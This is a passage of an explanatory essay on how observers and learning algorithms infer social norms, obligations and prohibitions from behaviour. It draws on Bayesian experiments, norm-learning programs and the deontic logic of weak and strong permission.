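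Mistaking a habit for an obligation can also create the obligation. If enough people in the cinema town come to believe that everyone ought to go on Saturdays, they will start to criticise those who stay at home and accept absence as a reason for the criticism. The town will then have a rule by Hart's tests, although attendance has not changed. In a news release from Karolinska Institutet (2017), Björn Lindström suggests that the link between what is common and what is seen as moral could explain why moral attitudes change over time.

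### Belief in a norm as more of the group conforms

*A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing pure frequency data. In three experiments with 32 adults each, participants watched groups of five identical cartoon characters. Four of these could move to a bottom corner of the screen, either in a straight line or by jumping, and the fifth served only as the subject of the questions. No character reacted to what another did.

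Before and after the movements, participants used a slider to rate how likely it was that a norm existed, from 0% ("definitely not exist") to 100% ("definitely exists"). The researchers treated straight-line movement as the behaviour that fitted the norm. The initial ratings did not differ reliably from 50%.

In the first experiment, one to four characters moved in a straight line while the rest stayed still. The average rating was above 50% with one mover and rose with each additional mover. In the second, all four moved, and those that did not go straight jumped. The average rating was below 50% when one character went straight, not reliably different from 50% when two did, and well above 50% when three or four did.

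The third experiment repeated the second with new participants, who also rated how likely it was that the fifth character wanted to move in a straight line. The average ratings afterwards were as follows:

| Characters moving in a straight line | A norm exists | The fifth character wants to do it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | 55% |
| 50% | 57% | 62% |
| 75% | 75% | 68% |
| 100% | 85% | 74% |

This time, the 57% was reliably above the midpoint, so the two experiments disagree slightly about an evenly split group.

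Participants had no way to answer "merely permitted". Those who thought the characters were free to move as they liked had to give a low rating, as did those who thought the norm required jumping. A low rating when one character went straight and three jumped could therefore reflect either belief. A high rating does not show whether the participant thought moving straight was obligatory or only recommended. The experiment shows that belief in some norm rises with conformity, but not that people would pick "obligatory" if they could choose from all four deontic categories.

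Duan and colleagues also tested whether people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They asked each participant how likely the observed movements would be with and without a norm. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a norm exists, then sees all four characters go straight, and considers this 90% likely with a norm and 30% likely without one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a norm exists rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. Ratings calculated this way predicted the participants' actual ratings.

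A simpler model that only counted movements also predicted the ratings, but more coarsely. When the researchers allowed for differences between the experimental conditions, the counting model's estimates became too uncertain to be useful. The Bayesian model did better, although its 95% intervals in the first two experiments also narrowly included zero.

The result still depends on how likely the observer thinks the behaviour would be without a norm, which is 30% in the example. A straight line is also the shortest way to a corner, so a participant might reasonably put the chance of four straight lines without a norm at 80%. The same observation would then raise belief in a norm from 50% to only 53%.

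Participants had not seen the fifth character move to a corner, but as more of the others went straight, they became more confident both that it wanted to do the same and that a norm existed. If either a norm or a shared desire would be enough to explain the movements, evidence for one should weaken the case for the other. Duan and colleagues compared three models of how participants related norms and desires, and the best was one in which people infer them independently. If that is right, people may infer a norm without first considering whether everyone simply likes doing the same thing.

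### A learner that starts from obligation

Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, built the step from "done" to "required" into a computer program on purpose. The program watches demonstrators carry out a task and assumes that they all follow the same norms. For each state of the environment, such as a shopper's position in a supermarket, it proceeds as follows:

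1. When it first sees a demonstrator take an action in that state, it marks the action as obligatory.
2. If later demonstrators take the same action there, it changes nothing.
3. If one of them takes a different action, it removes the obligation and marks both actions as permitted. Any further alternatives join the permitted set.
4. It treats every action that it has not seen in that state as forbidden, unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary.

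Suppose two shoppers walk from the entrance of a supermarket to the baskets. One turns left past the fish counter, and the other goes straight on along the shelves. The program has recorded two actions at the entrance, so it marks both as permitted. The routes don't meet again until the baskets, so the program has recorded only one action at each position in between, and it marks each of those actions as obligatory. Under these labels, a shopper may choose either route but must then follow it exactly. The program then uses reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, to find out which choice at the entrance is better.

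Scheutz and Little tested this in a simulated supermarket with 437 positions. Their demonstrator was a program they had already trained to reach the baskets. It lost one point for each step and 50 for each norm violation, and gained 1,000 on arrival. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner marked a single action as obligatory in 278 (80%) of the 349 positions where it might have to act.

Hardly any of these can be real obligations in the simulation. It checks for violations of twelve norms, including those against shoplifting, collisions and leaving a cart unattended, but none requires a shopper to cross an open floor in a particular direction. Shoppers were usually allowed to stand still, too. The demonstrator moved in a particular direction mostly because extra steps lowered its score, and the learner recorded these moves as obligations.

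There is a good safety argument for the design. If the demonstrators never break a norm and every action has a predictable result, then a program that copies only what it has seen cannot break one either. The program might miss a shorter route if it wrongly marks a step as obligatory, but it might run into another shopper if it wrongly marks one as permitted. An ordinary reinforcement learner has to break norms to learn them, and when learning the full shopping task from scratch it could commit more than 50 violations in a single early attempt, whereas Scheutz and Little's program committed none. Their program also reached the baskets almost every time from the start of training, while an unconstrained learner needed about 1,500 attempts to do so reliably.

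Scheutz and Little do not claim that the program finds the actual norms. They call it "maximally conservative" and say that an action it marks as obligatory in a given state may just be the best one available there. They add that in a less predictable environment the program might land in a state that no demonstrator had visited, where it would treat every action as forbidden and have no way to get out.

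Scheutz and Little count the program's ability to explain its actions among the advantages of their approach, but it makes the mistaken labels matter more. A second algorithm looks for places that different demonstrations have in common and records what changed between them. From two shopping trips with different lists, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. Scheutz and Little suggest that a robot could then say "I had to pay before leaving the store", which would be true of anyone leaving with food. The same method would also let it say that it had to take a basket, but a shopper who wants one lettuce may carry it to the till. Both statements may be harmless when the task is to buy what is on a list, but a robot that used them to judge other customers would find fault with people who had done nothing wrong.

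The program cannot tell Hart's two examples apart. If every resident goes to the cinema and every man bares his head in church, it marks both acts as obligatory. If one resident then stays at home and one man keeps his hat on, it marks all four options as permitted, even if the whole congregation glares at the man. It would likewise mark returning a borrowed car late as permitted, because the neighbour's log contains ten late returns. It avoids that mistake only if someone has already removed the rule-breakers from the data, which requires knowing the rules.

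### Norms are shared, but so are many desires

A more careful observer could ask who does the act as well as how often, assuming that norms are shared while desires vary. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* proposes that ordinary people assume this too. On that assumption, if twenty unrelated diners all return their trays, a norm seems more likely than twenty separate habits.

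People pay attention to the number of different actors. Endress and Ahmed (2022), in *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, had participants read the journal of a traveller who spent ten days in each of several imaginary cities. In some cities he saw the same person do something every day, such as pantomiming in the station, and in others he saw ten different people do it once each. Participants rated the behaviour as more common and more morally acceptable when ten people had done it, although the number of acts was the same. In *Using Behavioral Consensus to Learn about Social Conventions in Early Childhood*, preschool children were also more likely to show a social preference when several group members did something than when one member did it equally often.

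Endress and Ahmed explain why this is reasonable. An observer who assumes that people behave consistently learns little from seeing the same person again, but each new person is fresh evidence about the group. In their model, the evidence that a behaviour is typical of the group, as opposed to a quirk of exceptional people, is

1 / ((1 − ε) × β/α + ε)^T,

where T is the number of different people seen doing it. Here α is how likely the behaviour is where it is typical, β is its lower rate in the general population, and ε is the share of exceptional people. If β is half of α and ε is 10%, one person multiplies the odds of "typical" by 1.8, however often that person pantomimes. Ten different people multiply them by about 395. But the conclusion concerns only what is typical, and Hart's cinema-goers are typical too.

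The proposal about shared norms has had only limited testing. The tray and litter scenarios in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* each had only one person who could break the norm, and the only other person was there to enforce it. Many participants were also certain of the norm before they saw anyone act. The paper sets aside the question of how people infer what is required from what is merely usual.

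Inferring an obligation from a common act fails whenever people want the same thing. In a sudden downpour, a hundred strangers with different jobs, ages and tastes all put up umbrellas, though none of them would have wronged anyone by getting wet. The program that Shah and colleagues tested had the same problem with tiles that none of its agents had any reason to visit.

Habits can also spread without anyone treating them as standards. If the cinema is the only place open on Saturday nights, people who would rather dance or play cards will go there because their friends do. An observer who counts each person as independent evidence of a norm will overestimate the case for it, because most are following the others.

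Conventions are even harder to tell apart from obligations because, like many real norms, they are shared and often arbitrary. Deutchman and colleagues draw on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who holds that people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and also think that others expect it of them. A convention can persist with only the first expectation. If everyone in an office has lunch at one o'clock, a new employee who wants company will do the same, whatever time she would otherwise choose, although none of her colleagues would blame her for eating at noon. If the manager later made one o'clock compulsory so that someone was always at the desk before then, the number of people eating at one might not change.

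Looking for shared behaviour can also lead an observer to miss real duties, because many obligations apply to only one person. Ana has to return the car by noon because she agreed to, while another borrower on the street may have agreed to six o'clock or the following Sunday. An observer who compared the borrowers would find no common return time and might attribute Ana's punctuality to personal preference.

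## Prohibition and rarity: when a permitted act looks forbidden

The opposite mistake is to conclude that an act is forbidden because people rarely do it. If none of the 100 borrowers on Ana's street ate breakfast in the borrowed car, that alone would be a poor reason to think the lenders prohibit it. Scheutz and Little deliberately built this inference into their program, which forbids every action absent from its observations. People show a similar but milder tendency, and participants in a study by Deutchman and colleagues thought less well of acts that they learned were rare.

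### Why permitted acts may be rare

A permitted act may be rare or absent for at least six reasons:

- Nobody wants to do it. Diners do not put mustard on ice cream, although restaurants would let them.
- It costs too much. Few people take a taxi from Edinburgh to London.
- The occasion seldom arises. Hardly anyone in Dubai builds a snowman.
- A better option exists. Few office workers send a fax when they could send an email.
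- Nobody has thought of it. Travellers carried heavy suitcases through stations for decades before suitcases with wheels became common.
- The sample is small. If one swimmer in twenty uses the diving board, an observer who watches ten swimmers has a 60% chance of seeing nobody use it.

In the u + n model, dislike, effort or expense, and better options all lower inclination. Fewer people are in a position to do the act when they lack the occasion or never think of it. A small sample doesn't change the true rate but makes the observed rate unreliable, and this is the only one of these problems that more observation removes. For example, an observer who stays longer at the pool will see some divers, but one who stays longer in Dubai still won't see many snowmen, because people there rarely have snow to build them with.

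### When absence is evidence of a prohibition

The absence of an act is good evidence that it is prohibited when many people would have done it if it were allowed. Suppose a dentist's waiting room has an open plate of biscuits on the counter, with no sign to show whether they are for patients or only for staff. If patients may take one, half will leave the plate alone anyway, and if they may not, 98% will. Ten patients wait beside the plate, and none takes a biscuit.

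Each abstention is 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 times as likely under a prohibition as under a permission, so ten abstentions are 1.96^10, or about 837, times as likely.

The same observer wonders whether patients may sit on the floor while chairs are free. Only 2% would do so if it were permitted, and 0.1% if it were forbidden. Seeing ten patients stay off the floor therefore favours a prohibition by a likelihood ratio of (0.999/0.98)^10, or about 1.2 to 1.

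By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies her initial odds by these ratios. In the table, her initial probability for each prohibition is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19.

| | Taking a biscuit | Sitting on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of abstaining if forbidden | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Chance of abstaining if permitted | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Ratio after one abstention | 1.96 | 1.02 |
| Ratio after ten abstentions | 837 | 1.2 |
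| Belief in a prohibition after ten abstentions | 98% | 6% |

About 350 patients in a row would have to stay off the floor to provide as much evidence as ten who ignore the biscuits. Even if nobody ever broke a ban on sitting on the floor, ten abstentions would favour the ban by a factor of only (1/0.98)^10, still about 1.2. The evidence is weak because 98% of patients would use a chair even without a ban.

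Seeing one person do the act is much more informative than seeing one person not do it. A patient is 20 times as likely to sit on the floor if it is permitted as if it is forbidden, so one patient who sits on the floor outweighs the evidence from well over a hundred who do not.

The figure of 837 assumes that the observer knows how tempting the biscuits are. Suppose instead that she thinks there is a 10% chance they are stale, which would make taking one no more attractive than sitting on the floor. Ten abstentions then favour a prohibition by only about 10 to 1, because stale biscuits would explain them almost as well as a prohibition would. Her belief in a prohibition rises from 5% to 35% instead of 98%.

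The calculation also assumes that all ten patients had a real opportunity. If a vase hid the plate from eight of them, only the other two provide evidence, and the ratio is 1.96², or 3.8 to 1.

Finally, the observations have to be independent. If nine patients copied the first, the ratio is 1.96, the same as if the observer had watched one person. Copying is likely in this sort of case because a patient who is unsure of the rule may take the untouched plate as a hint.

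### Learning constraints from tempting alternatives

Inverse constraint learning, in which the expert's reward is given, uses the same reasoning. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) work out how an agent that maximised only the reward would behave, then compare this with what the expert did. If breaking a few plates would get the washing-up done sooner and the expert never breaks any, breaking plates is probably forbidden.

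With a single task, this method tends to forbid far too much. The learner explores widely during training, so the easiest way to distinguish it from the expert is to forbid every state the expert did not visit. A robot trained only on demonstrations of making toast might learn that the sink is forbidden. Kim and colleagues therefore use demonstrations of several tasks in the same environment. If the expert also washes up, the sink is no longer forbidden, but breaking plates still is, because the expert breaks none in either task.

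Two candidate constraints cannot be told apart if they differ only in states that the expert never enters, because the demonstrations fit both. Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the learner could recover the exact constraint. It requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which means thirty for an environment with ten states and three actions. The constraint must also keep every one of those experts from earning a higher reward. They regard exact recovery as unrealistic in most problems and aim instead for behaviour that is about as safe as the expert's and earns at least as much reward.

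They also assume that the learner knows each expert's goal. The program that Shah and colleagues tested had to infer its agents' preferences as well, so it had less information for judging which untaken actions would have tempted them.

Another option is to create the missing occasions. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) repeatedly selects start and end points for the next demonstration so that the expert's route will reduce uncertainty about the constraint. It does not need anyone to demonstrate a violation, and it was tested on systems including a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm. An observer in the waiting room could do something similar by putting out fresh biscuits just before lunch.

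Careful drivers avoid the last stretch before the cliff edge, although it is permitted. The length of this stretch depends on the vehicle. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, a constraint learned from one vehicle may therefore not suit another. A van might go too near the edge to stop if it learned from a sports car, and a sports car that learned from a van would stay needlessly far away.

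### A test without sanctions

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) tested how well a Bayesian learner could find norms when nobody enforced them. In a simulated orchard beside a river, agents earned rewards by eating apples, which grew back more slowly as the river got dirtier. Three experienced agents, called the cleaner, the farmer and the egalitarian, followed five norms. One prohibited taking apples from another agent's territory. Others required the cleaner to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty and the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples.

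A fourth agent watched the others for 300 steps and considered 68 candidate norms, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. It gave each norm an initial probability of 5% and accepted it once that probability reached 95%. It updated these probabilities by calculating how likely the others' actions would be if a given norm were in force, taking into account what they stood to gain. Walking past a neighbour's apples was therefore evidence of a norm, just as walking past the biscuits was in the patients' case.

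Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan measured recall, the share of the norms in force that the learner accepted, and precision, the share of the accepted norms that were actually in force. The averages with all five norms in force were as follows:

| Steps observed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

By the end, the learner had found most of the real norms, but about two thirds of the norms it accepted were false. The averages imply that it accepted roughly thirteen norms, of which four were real. Precision fell as the learner saw more. In runs where the experienced agents followed only one norm, final recall was 0.57 and final precision was 0.06, which implies about nine false norms, roughly as many as in the overall averages.

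Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute some of these errors to what they call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the learner sometimes concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never became that dirty and they never had the chance to break such a rule.

By the reasoning used for the biscuits, the probability should have stayed at 5%, because an occasion that never arises provides no evidence either way. One possible explanation for the change is that agents who would have to stand still beside a very dirty river have a good reason to keep it clean. The learner may then have taken the cleaning as a sign of the prohibition, although the agents had other reasons to clean.

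Other errors came from overlapping candidates. If the cleaner must clean the river whenever it is more than 30% dirty, it must also clean it whenever it is more than 40% dirty, and both rules were on the list. The learner assessed each candidate as if it were the only norm, so the same cleaning counted in favour of both. A learner that assessed the candidates together could have detected that the 30% rule already explained the cleaning. These errors are fairly harmless, since anyone who follows the real rule also follows the extra one, so the learner did better than its precision of 0.32 suggests. The prohibition on moving is a more serious error because it would stop an agent from doing something permitted.

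The learner also made the reverse error with the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to pay, and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this duty was 0.4, and it often concluded that no such duty existed. An act that is hard to perform can therefore look forbidden when it is permitted, or optional when it is required. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that better learners should distinguish people who fail to meet a duty from people who have none.

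In a further experiment, three learners began with no established norms and tried out norms they thought might exist. They watched one another, and their beliefs gradually converged. The prohibition on moving beside a river more than 55% dirty was among the norms that emerged most often. Some groups also came to believe that agents must not move while facing east. The agents were built to be reluctant to break any norm they believed in, which helped useless rules persist.

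Prohibitions also spread more easily than duties. As new agents replaced old ones, a prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, while duties often disappeared even when agents lived for 600. Every agent followed the prohibition, so a newcomer could learn it from all five others. But a duty belonged to one role, and a newcomer had only one other agent in that role to watch.

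### Searching behaviour for prohibitions

Norm mining is the automatic extraction of norms from records of behaviour or text. In *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies and asked, among other things, how programs can detect prohibitions without observing enforcement. Most of the methods assume that the rarer an act is, the more likely it is to be forbidden.

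The simplest methods identify rare behaviour. A program that recorded what people did in a lift might list everything they did less often than some threshold. Smoking would be on the list, but so would doing a crossword. Recording enough people can rule out a small sample as the explanation for an act's rarity, but it can't rule out any of the other causes.

Other methods look for missing steps in an expected sequence. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies*, describe a restaurant where customers arrive, order, eat, pay, tip and leave. They note that tipping is expected in the United States but not in New Zealand. A program that had learned the American sequence would repeatedly find the tip missing in New Zealand. Even with evidence that the customers had an occasion to tip and that people, at least elsewhere, have thought of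 tipping, it might classify tipping as forbidden when the customers just saw no reason to pay more than the bill.

Oren and Meneguzzi's program compares an agent's plan with the alternatives and lists any step that appears only in the alternatives as a possible prohibition. For the traveller who reached Paris without passing through London, it lists "no travel through London". The basic version permanently removes this entry as soon as any traveller passes through London. A later version uses counts and a threshold to allow for occasional violations.

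This comparison shows that the traveller could have gone through London, and the method assumes that all agents know the available plans. It can therefore rule out lack of opportunity and ignorance of the route as reasons for avoiding London. Practical drawbacks are harder to rule out. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that everyone knows which roads have potholes, but their basic algorithm treats all the alternatives alike, so a road that every driver avoids because of its potholes would stay on the list of possible prohibitions.

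*Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (2020) applies Bayesian reasoning to a record of events between countries. A statistical model estimates how likely each event is, given the events before it, and the program compares the odds that a norm exists with the odds that it does not. This addresses the problem of permitted acts that look forbidden because they are rare. If countries seldom take a certain step in any circumstances, its absence from a few sequences of events is only weak evidence of a prohibition. But the model's estimates of what is normal come from the same records, so a prohibition that every country obeys may look like an ordinary lack of interest.

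The methods differ in which causes of rarity they can exclude:

| Method | Causes it can exclude | Causes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Infrequent patterns | Small sample, given enough observations | All the others |
| Missing steps in a sequence | No occasion; usually also no idea | Dislike, cost, a better option |
| Oren and Meneguzzi's comparison of plans | No occasion, no idea | Dislike, cost, a better option |
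| Predicted events between countries | Small sample; any cause that makes the act rare in general | Causes peculiar to the countries or situation concerned |

The methods that examine sequences and plans also need many cases before they can rule out a small sample as the explanation. Alcaraz and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone does not determine what is prohibited, and that rarity is an especially poor guide where agents have many possible actions, because most of those actions are irrelevant to anyone's goals. The evidence for the methods is also thin. Six of the 35 studies report no experimental results, and thirteen test only on toy examples.

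Alcaraz (2026) warns in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that some methods cannot distinguish personal principles from the norms of a group, which matters when the people concerned have many principles of their own. If the six regulars at a café are all vegetarians, a program may infer that the café forbids customers to order the bacon roll on its menu.

The review also misleadingly lists earlier work by Savarimuthu and colleagues among the methods that do without enforcement. They describe an approach that begins when the program detects a sanction, such as one agent yelling at another for dropping litter, and then searches earlier events for the cause. This avoids the problem of rarity because the program learns from both what agents did and how others responded. But it cannot discover a prohibition that nobody breaks, and if sanctions stop because everyone has started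 complying, the program may delete a norm that is still in force.

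## Weak and strong permission

Suppose a café sells bacon rolls, but its six regulars are all vegetarians and never order one. They read newspapers there every morning, although the owner has never considered whether customers may read. Both ordering a roll and reading are permitted. Philosophers call ordering a roll strongly permitted, because the owner has offered the rolls to customers. They call reading weakly permitted, because it is permitted only in the sense that nobody has forbidden it.

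### Granted and ungranted permissions

Von Wright (1963), in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*, drew this distinction for norms that an authority issues, such as the laws of a state. He had earlier accepted that permitting an act is the same as not forbidding it. He changed his mind partly because nobody can list every possible act. New skills and institutions bring new kinds of act with them, and any authority leaves a great many acts unconsidered. He therefore defined two notions:

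- An act is weakly permitted if it is not forbidden.
- An act is strongly permitted if it is not forbidden and is also "subject to norm", which means roughly that the authority has considered it and decided to allow it.

Every strongly permitted act is therefore weakly permitted too. The authority need not have mentioned the act, because a permission can follow from other norms. For example, an owner who requires customers to pay at the till has also permitted them to pay there. Weak permission, by contrast, is not a norm in von Wright's view.

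The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin define the difference relative to a system of norms. On this approach, an act is strongly permitted only if some norm in the system explicitly permits it, and weakly permitted if the system does not forbid it (Governatori and Rotolo, 2019, *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*). A customer can prove that the bacon roll is available by pointing to one line of the menu, but she would need the complete house rules to prove that reading is allowed.

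Ordering the roll and reading the paper are both merely permitted, and they differ only in how they came to be permitted. Strong permission is therefore not a fifth deontic category. A strong permission may also cover an obligatory act, since "customers may use the coat hooks" leaves open whether they may keep their coats on. According to *Permission in a Kelsenian Perspective* (Ciabattoni, Parent and Sartor, 2023), the legal theorist Hans Kelsen instead took a permission to cover both an act and its omission, so that nothing could be both permitted and obligatory. In von Wright's terms, those are two permissions, one to use the hooks and one not to.

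### The free-choice sense of "strong"

Some logicians call an act strongly permitted when every way of doing it is permissible, whether or not anyone has granted permission. *Obligation Free Choice and the Logic of Weakest Permissions* notes the ambiguity and sets von Wright's sense aside. The other sense is closely connected with a puzzle about the word "or". Someone who hears "you may work or relax" normally concludes that she may work, that she may relax, and that the choice is hers. With P for "it is permitted that", the free-choice principle is

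P(p or q) → (P p and P q).

This looks harmless, but it leads to absurd results when combined with another plausible rule, that permission for an act extends to whatever the act logically implies:

1. Ana may read the paper.
2. If Ana reads the paper, then it is true that she reads the paper or smashes the window. So she may read the paper or smash the window.
3. By free choice, Ana may smash the window.

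Governatori and Rotolo drop the rule used in step 2. They also restrict free choice because of cases like a formal dinner where guests may eat or talk but must not talk while eating. Once a guest is eating, unrestricted free choice makes talking both permitted and forbidden. In their version, a strong permission for "p or q" gives a strong permission for each option only if both are at least weakly permitted. If p is forbidden, only the permission for q follows.

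Whether someone has granted a permission is a separate question from what the permission covers. An owner who tells customers they may sit inside or on the terrace has granted a permission in von Wright's sense, even if the terrace turns out to be closed for cleaning.

### Working out what a grant permits

An explicit permission usually implies others. In 2003, David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre showed how to derive these using input/output logic, which treats norms as rules whose inputs are facts about a situation and whose outputs are what ought to be done in it. A pair (a, x) means "if a is the case, x is obligatory". In some versions, outputs can also serve as inputs.

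Suppose a village hall has two obligations and one explicit permission:

- Obligation (hire, lock): anyone who hires the hall must lock up afterwards.
- Obligation (music, shut): if there is music after ten, the windows must be shut.
- Permission (hire, music): anyone who hires the hall may play music after ten.

To find out what a hirer is positively permitted to do, Makinson and van der Torre treat the permission as if it were one of the obligations and look at the output. The input "hire" now gives "lock" and "music", and "music" gives "shut". A hirer may therefore lock up, play late music and shut the windows. The permission to shut the windows is not in the code, but it follows from the permission to play late music and the duty to shut the windows when playing it. "Hang balloons" is not in the output, so hanging balloons is only weakly permitted.

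Write G for the obligations, A for the facts and O for the operation that produces the output. Then x is positively permitted if

x ∈ O(G ∪ Q, A),

where Q contains one explicit permission or none. It is weakly permitted if not-x ∉ O(G, A). Since Q may be empty, everything obligatory is positively permitted as well.

Q can contain at most one permission, because permissions do not always combine. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) point out in *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic* that Alice can be allowed to drink and allowed to drive without being allowed to do both together. Permissions can even contradict each other, as when someone may open a window and may also close it. If both went into Q, the output would contain a contradiction, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

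Olszewski and colleagues extend this account to a larger family of input/output logics, including some that combine norms only when the result is consistent. Their example is a citizen of both Luxembourg, where voting is compulsory, and Poland, where it is optional. Nobody may vote twice in the same European election, so the consistency check stops the duty to vote in Luxembourg and the permission to vote in Poland from combining into a permission to vote in both.

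They also recommend against splitting up some permissions. A doctor may permit a patient to take two medicines together when one is dangerous without the other. If permission extended to whatever the permitted act implies, as in the argument about the window, the patient would also be permitted to take the dangerous medicine alone.

For seven of the logics, Olszewski and colleagues prove that a fixed set of rules derives exactly the strong permissions that the definition gives. They have no such result for weak permission, which depends on showing that a prohibition cannot be derived. A more powerful logic, which derives more conclusions from the same norms, gives more strong permissions but fewer weak ones, because it also derives more prohibitions.

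### What an explicit permission changes

A strong, or explicit, permission can make an exception to a general ban. On Olszewski and colleagues' definition of "obligation with exceptions", an act is obligatory if the obligations require it and no strong permission allows its opposite. If a town forbids parking but explicitly permits it at weekends, drivers must refrain from parking on Monday but need not on Saturday. Weak permission could not create this exception, because parking on Saturday is weakly permitted only if nothing forbids it, and the general ban does.

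The exception also depends on a rule about which norm takes priority. Ciabattoni and colleagues consider a park code that forbids dogs and permits dogs on a leash. They classify this as a conflict, because a visitor who uses the permission violates the prohibition. If explicit permissions override bans, the code forbids only dogs that are off the leash.

Permissions can also conflict with bans that nobody has yet proposed. Suppose the hall's committee wants to forbid music after ten on Sundays. The code does not mention Sundays, but it lets anyone who hires the hall play late music, and some people hire it on Sundays. The new ban would forbid something that the code permits. Makinson and van der Torre call an act "dynamically" permitted if forbidding it would create a conflict of this kind with what the code already requires or positively permits. Balloons are not dynamically permitted, because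 the committee could ban them without creating such a conflict.

How much protection this gives depends on who granted the permission and who wants to withdraw it. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) presents a program that tracks what its users allow as they change their minds. If a user called Karli forbids it to share her medical records and later lets it tell her husband about her prescriptions, it treats the permission as an exception to the ban. If she first tells it to share her health conditions with her children and later forbids it to share her medical records, the later, wider ban cancels the permission. This is reasonable because Karli decides who sees her records. But if the villagers put the permission for late music in the hall's constitution, the committee may have no power to cancel it.

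A granted permission also gives people an answer to criticism. On Hart's account, members of a group that has a rule accept deviation from it as a good reason for criticism. If a neighbour complains about late music, the hirer can point to the permission, and the neighbour has to argue that the hall should change its rules. A hirer whose balloons annoy the neighbour can reply only that no rule forbids them, and the neighbour may say that the committee never thought about balloons. Olszewski and colleagues similarly rank the possible explanations of why an act is permitted. The strongest is that the act is obligatory, the next that it is strongly permitted, and the weakest that nothing prohibits it.

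Some grants of permission go further than others. In von Wright's terms, the committee tolerates late music if it only undertakes not to stop the music itself. It gives hirers a right if it also forbids others to stop them, for instance by cutting off the power. It gives them a claim if it also orders someone to make the music possible, for instance by requiring a caretaker to switch the power on. Von Wright's example is a constitutional right to work. Employers who have no vacancies do not prevent a man from working, but his right is of little use unless someone has to provide a job.

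### Can a code do without permissions?

Some legal theorists argue that permissive norms are unnecessary. Kazimierz Opałek and Jan Woleński hold that a normative system consists only of a finite set of basic obligations and whatever follows from them. This view is attractive because the town in the parking example could replace its ban and its permission with a single rule against parking from Monday to Friday, and the same drivers would be fined on the same days. In *Directives and Norms*, Ross (1968) also disputes von Wright's claim that permission cannot be defined as the negation of obligation. According to Ciabattoni and colleagues, Kelsen in his late work tended to treat permission as derogation, the full or partial repeal of a norm.

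One reply is that the shorter code gives the same verdicts as the original only until somebody changes it. Suppose the town later forbids all parking in the market square. Under the original code, the ban conflicts with the permission to park at weekends, so someone has to decide which norm prevails. The weekday rule in the shorter code doesn't conflict with the ban, so drivers lose weekend parking in the square without anyone having to consider whether they should.

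Another reply is that an authority can permit something that was never forbidden. A committee might announce that hirers may play late music in a hall where it has never been restricted. The announcement repeals no ban, but the hirers have still gained something.

Opponents of permissive norms can say that the hirers have gained a promise. If the committee has promised not to interfere with late music, it is under an ordinary prohibition against interfering. Von Wright found this kind of reduction attractive, but he doubted whether anyone can literally issue a prohibition to themselves and left the question open. *Overcoming von Wright's anxiety* (2024) returns to the problem and proposes an "aggregate" conception of permission, drawing on the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's analysis of legal relations.

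Von Wright rejected the view that all permission is merely the absence of a prohibition, and reducing strong permission to a promise does not imply that view. A committee that has promised not to ban late music is in a different position from one that has never discussed it, whether or not the promise counts as a permissive norm.

### Same behaviour, different permissions

How often people do something does not show whether it is strongly or weakly permitted. Perhaps no hirer has ever played music after ten, which the code expressly allows, while every party has balloons, which the code does not mention. The fact that people do something does not even show that it is weakly permitted, since people also do what is forbidden.

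Two hypothetical allotment sites, Northfield and Southfield, have 40 tenants each. On a typical summer Sunday, 12 tenants at each site light a barbecue, and nobody has ever objected. Northfield's tenancy agreement states that tenants may have barbecues, while Southfield's does not mention them. In the u + n model, barbecues are merely permitted at both sites, so norm pressure is 0, and a rate of 30% gives an inclination of −0.85. The model gives both sites the same values, and an observer who had only the counts could not tell them apart.

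After a dry spring, the committee at each site proposes a ban on open fires. At Southfield, the ban covers barbecues as soon as it comes into force. Tenants can argue that it is a bad rule, but they have no earlier decision to appeal to. At Northfield, the ban conflicts with the agreement. The committee has to exempt barbecues, persuade the tenants to change the agreement, or expect a dispute about which rule prevails.

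Suppose Northfield exempts barbecues from the ban. Its rate stays at 30%, while the illustrative norm pressure of −3 for forbidden acts lowers Southfield's from 30% to about 2%, or roughly one barbecue every Sunday. Nobody could have predicted this difference from counts taken before the ban.

### Natural liberty and residual prohibition

If tenants may do whatever the rules do not forbid, Southfield's tenants could have barbecues before the ban, because no rule mentioned them. In some places, though, people may do only what they have been given permission to do. A visitor to a museum's storeroom, for instance, should touch only what the curator has said she may touch.

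A closure principle is a rule for acts that the known norms do not cover. Two such principles are natural liberty, which permits whatever is not forbidden, and residual prohibition, which forbids whatever is not permitted.

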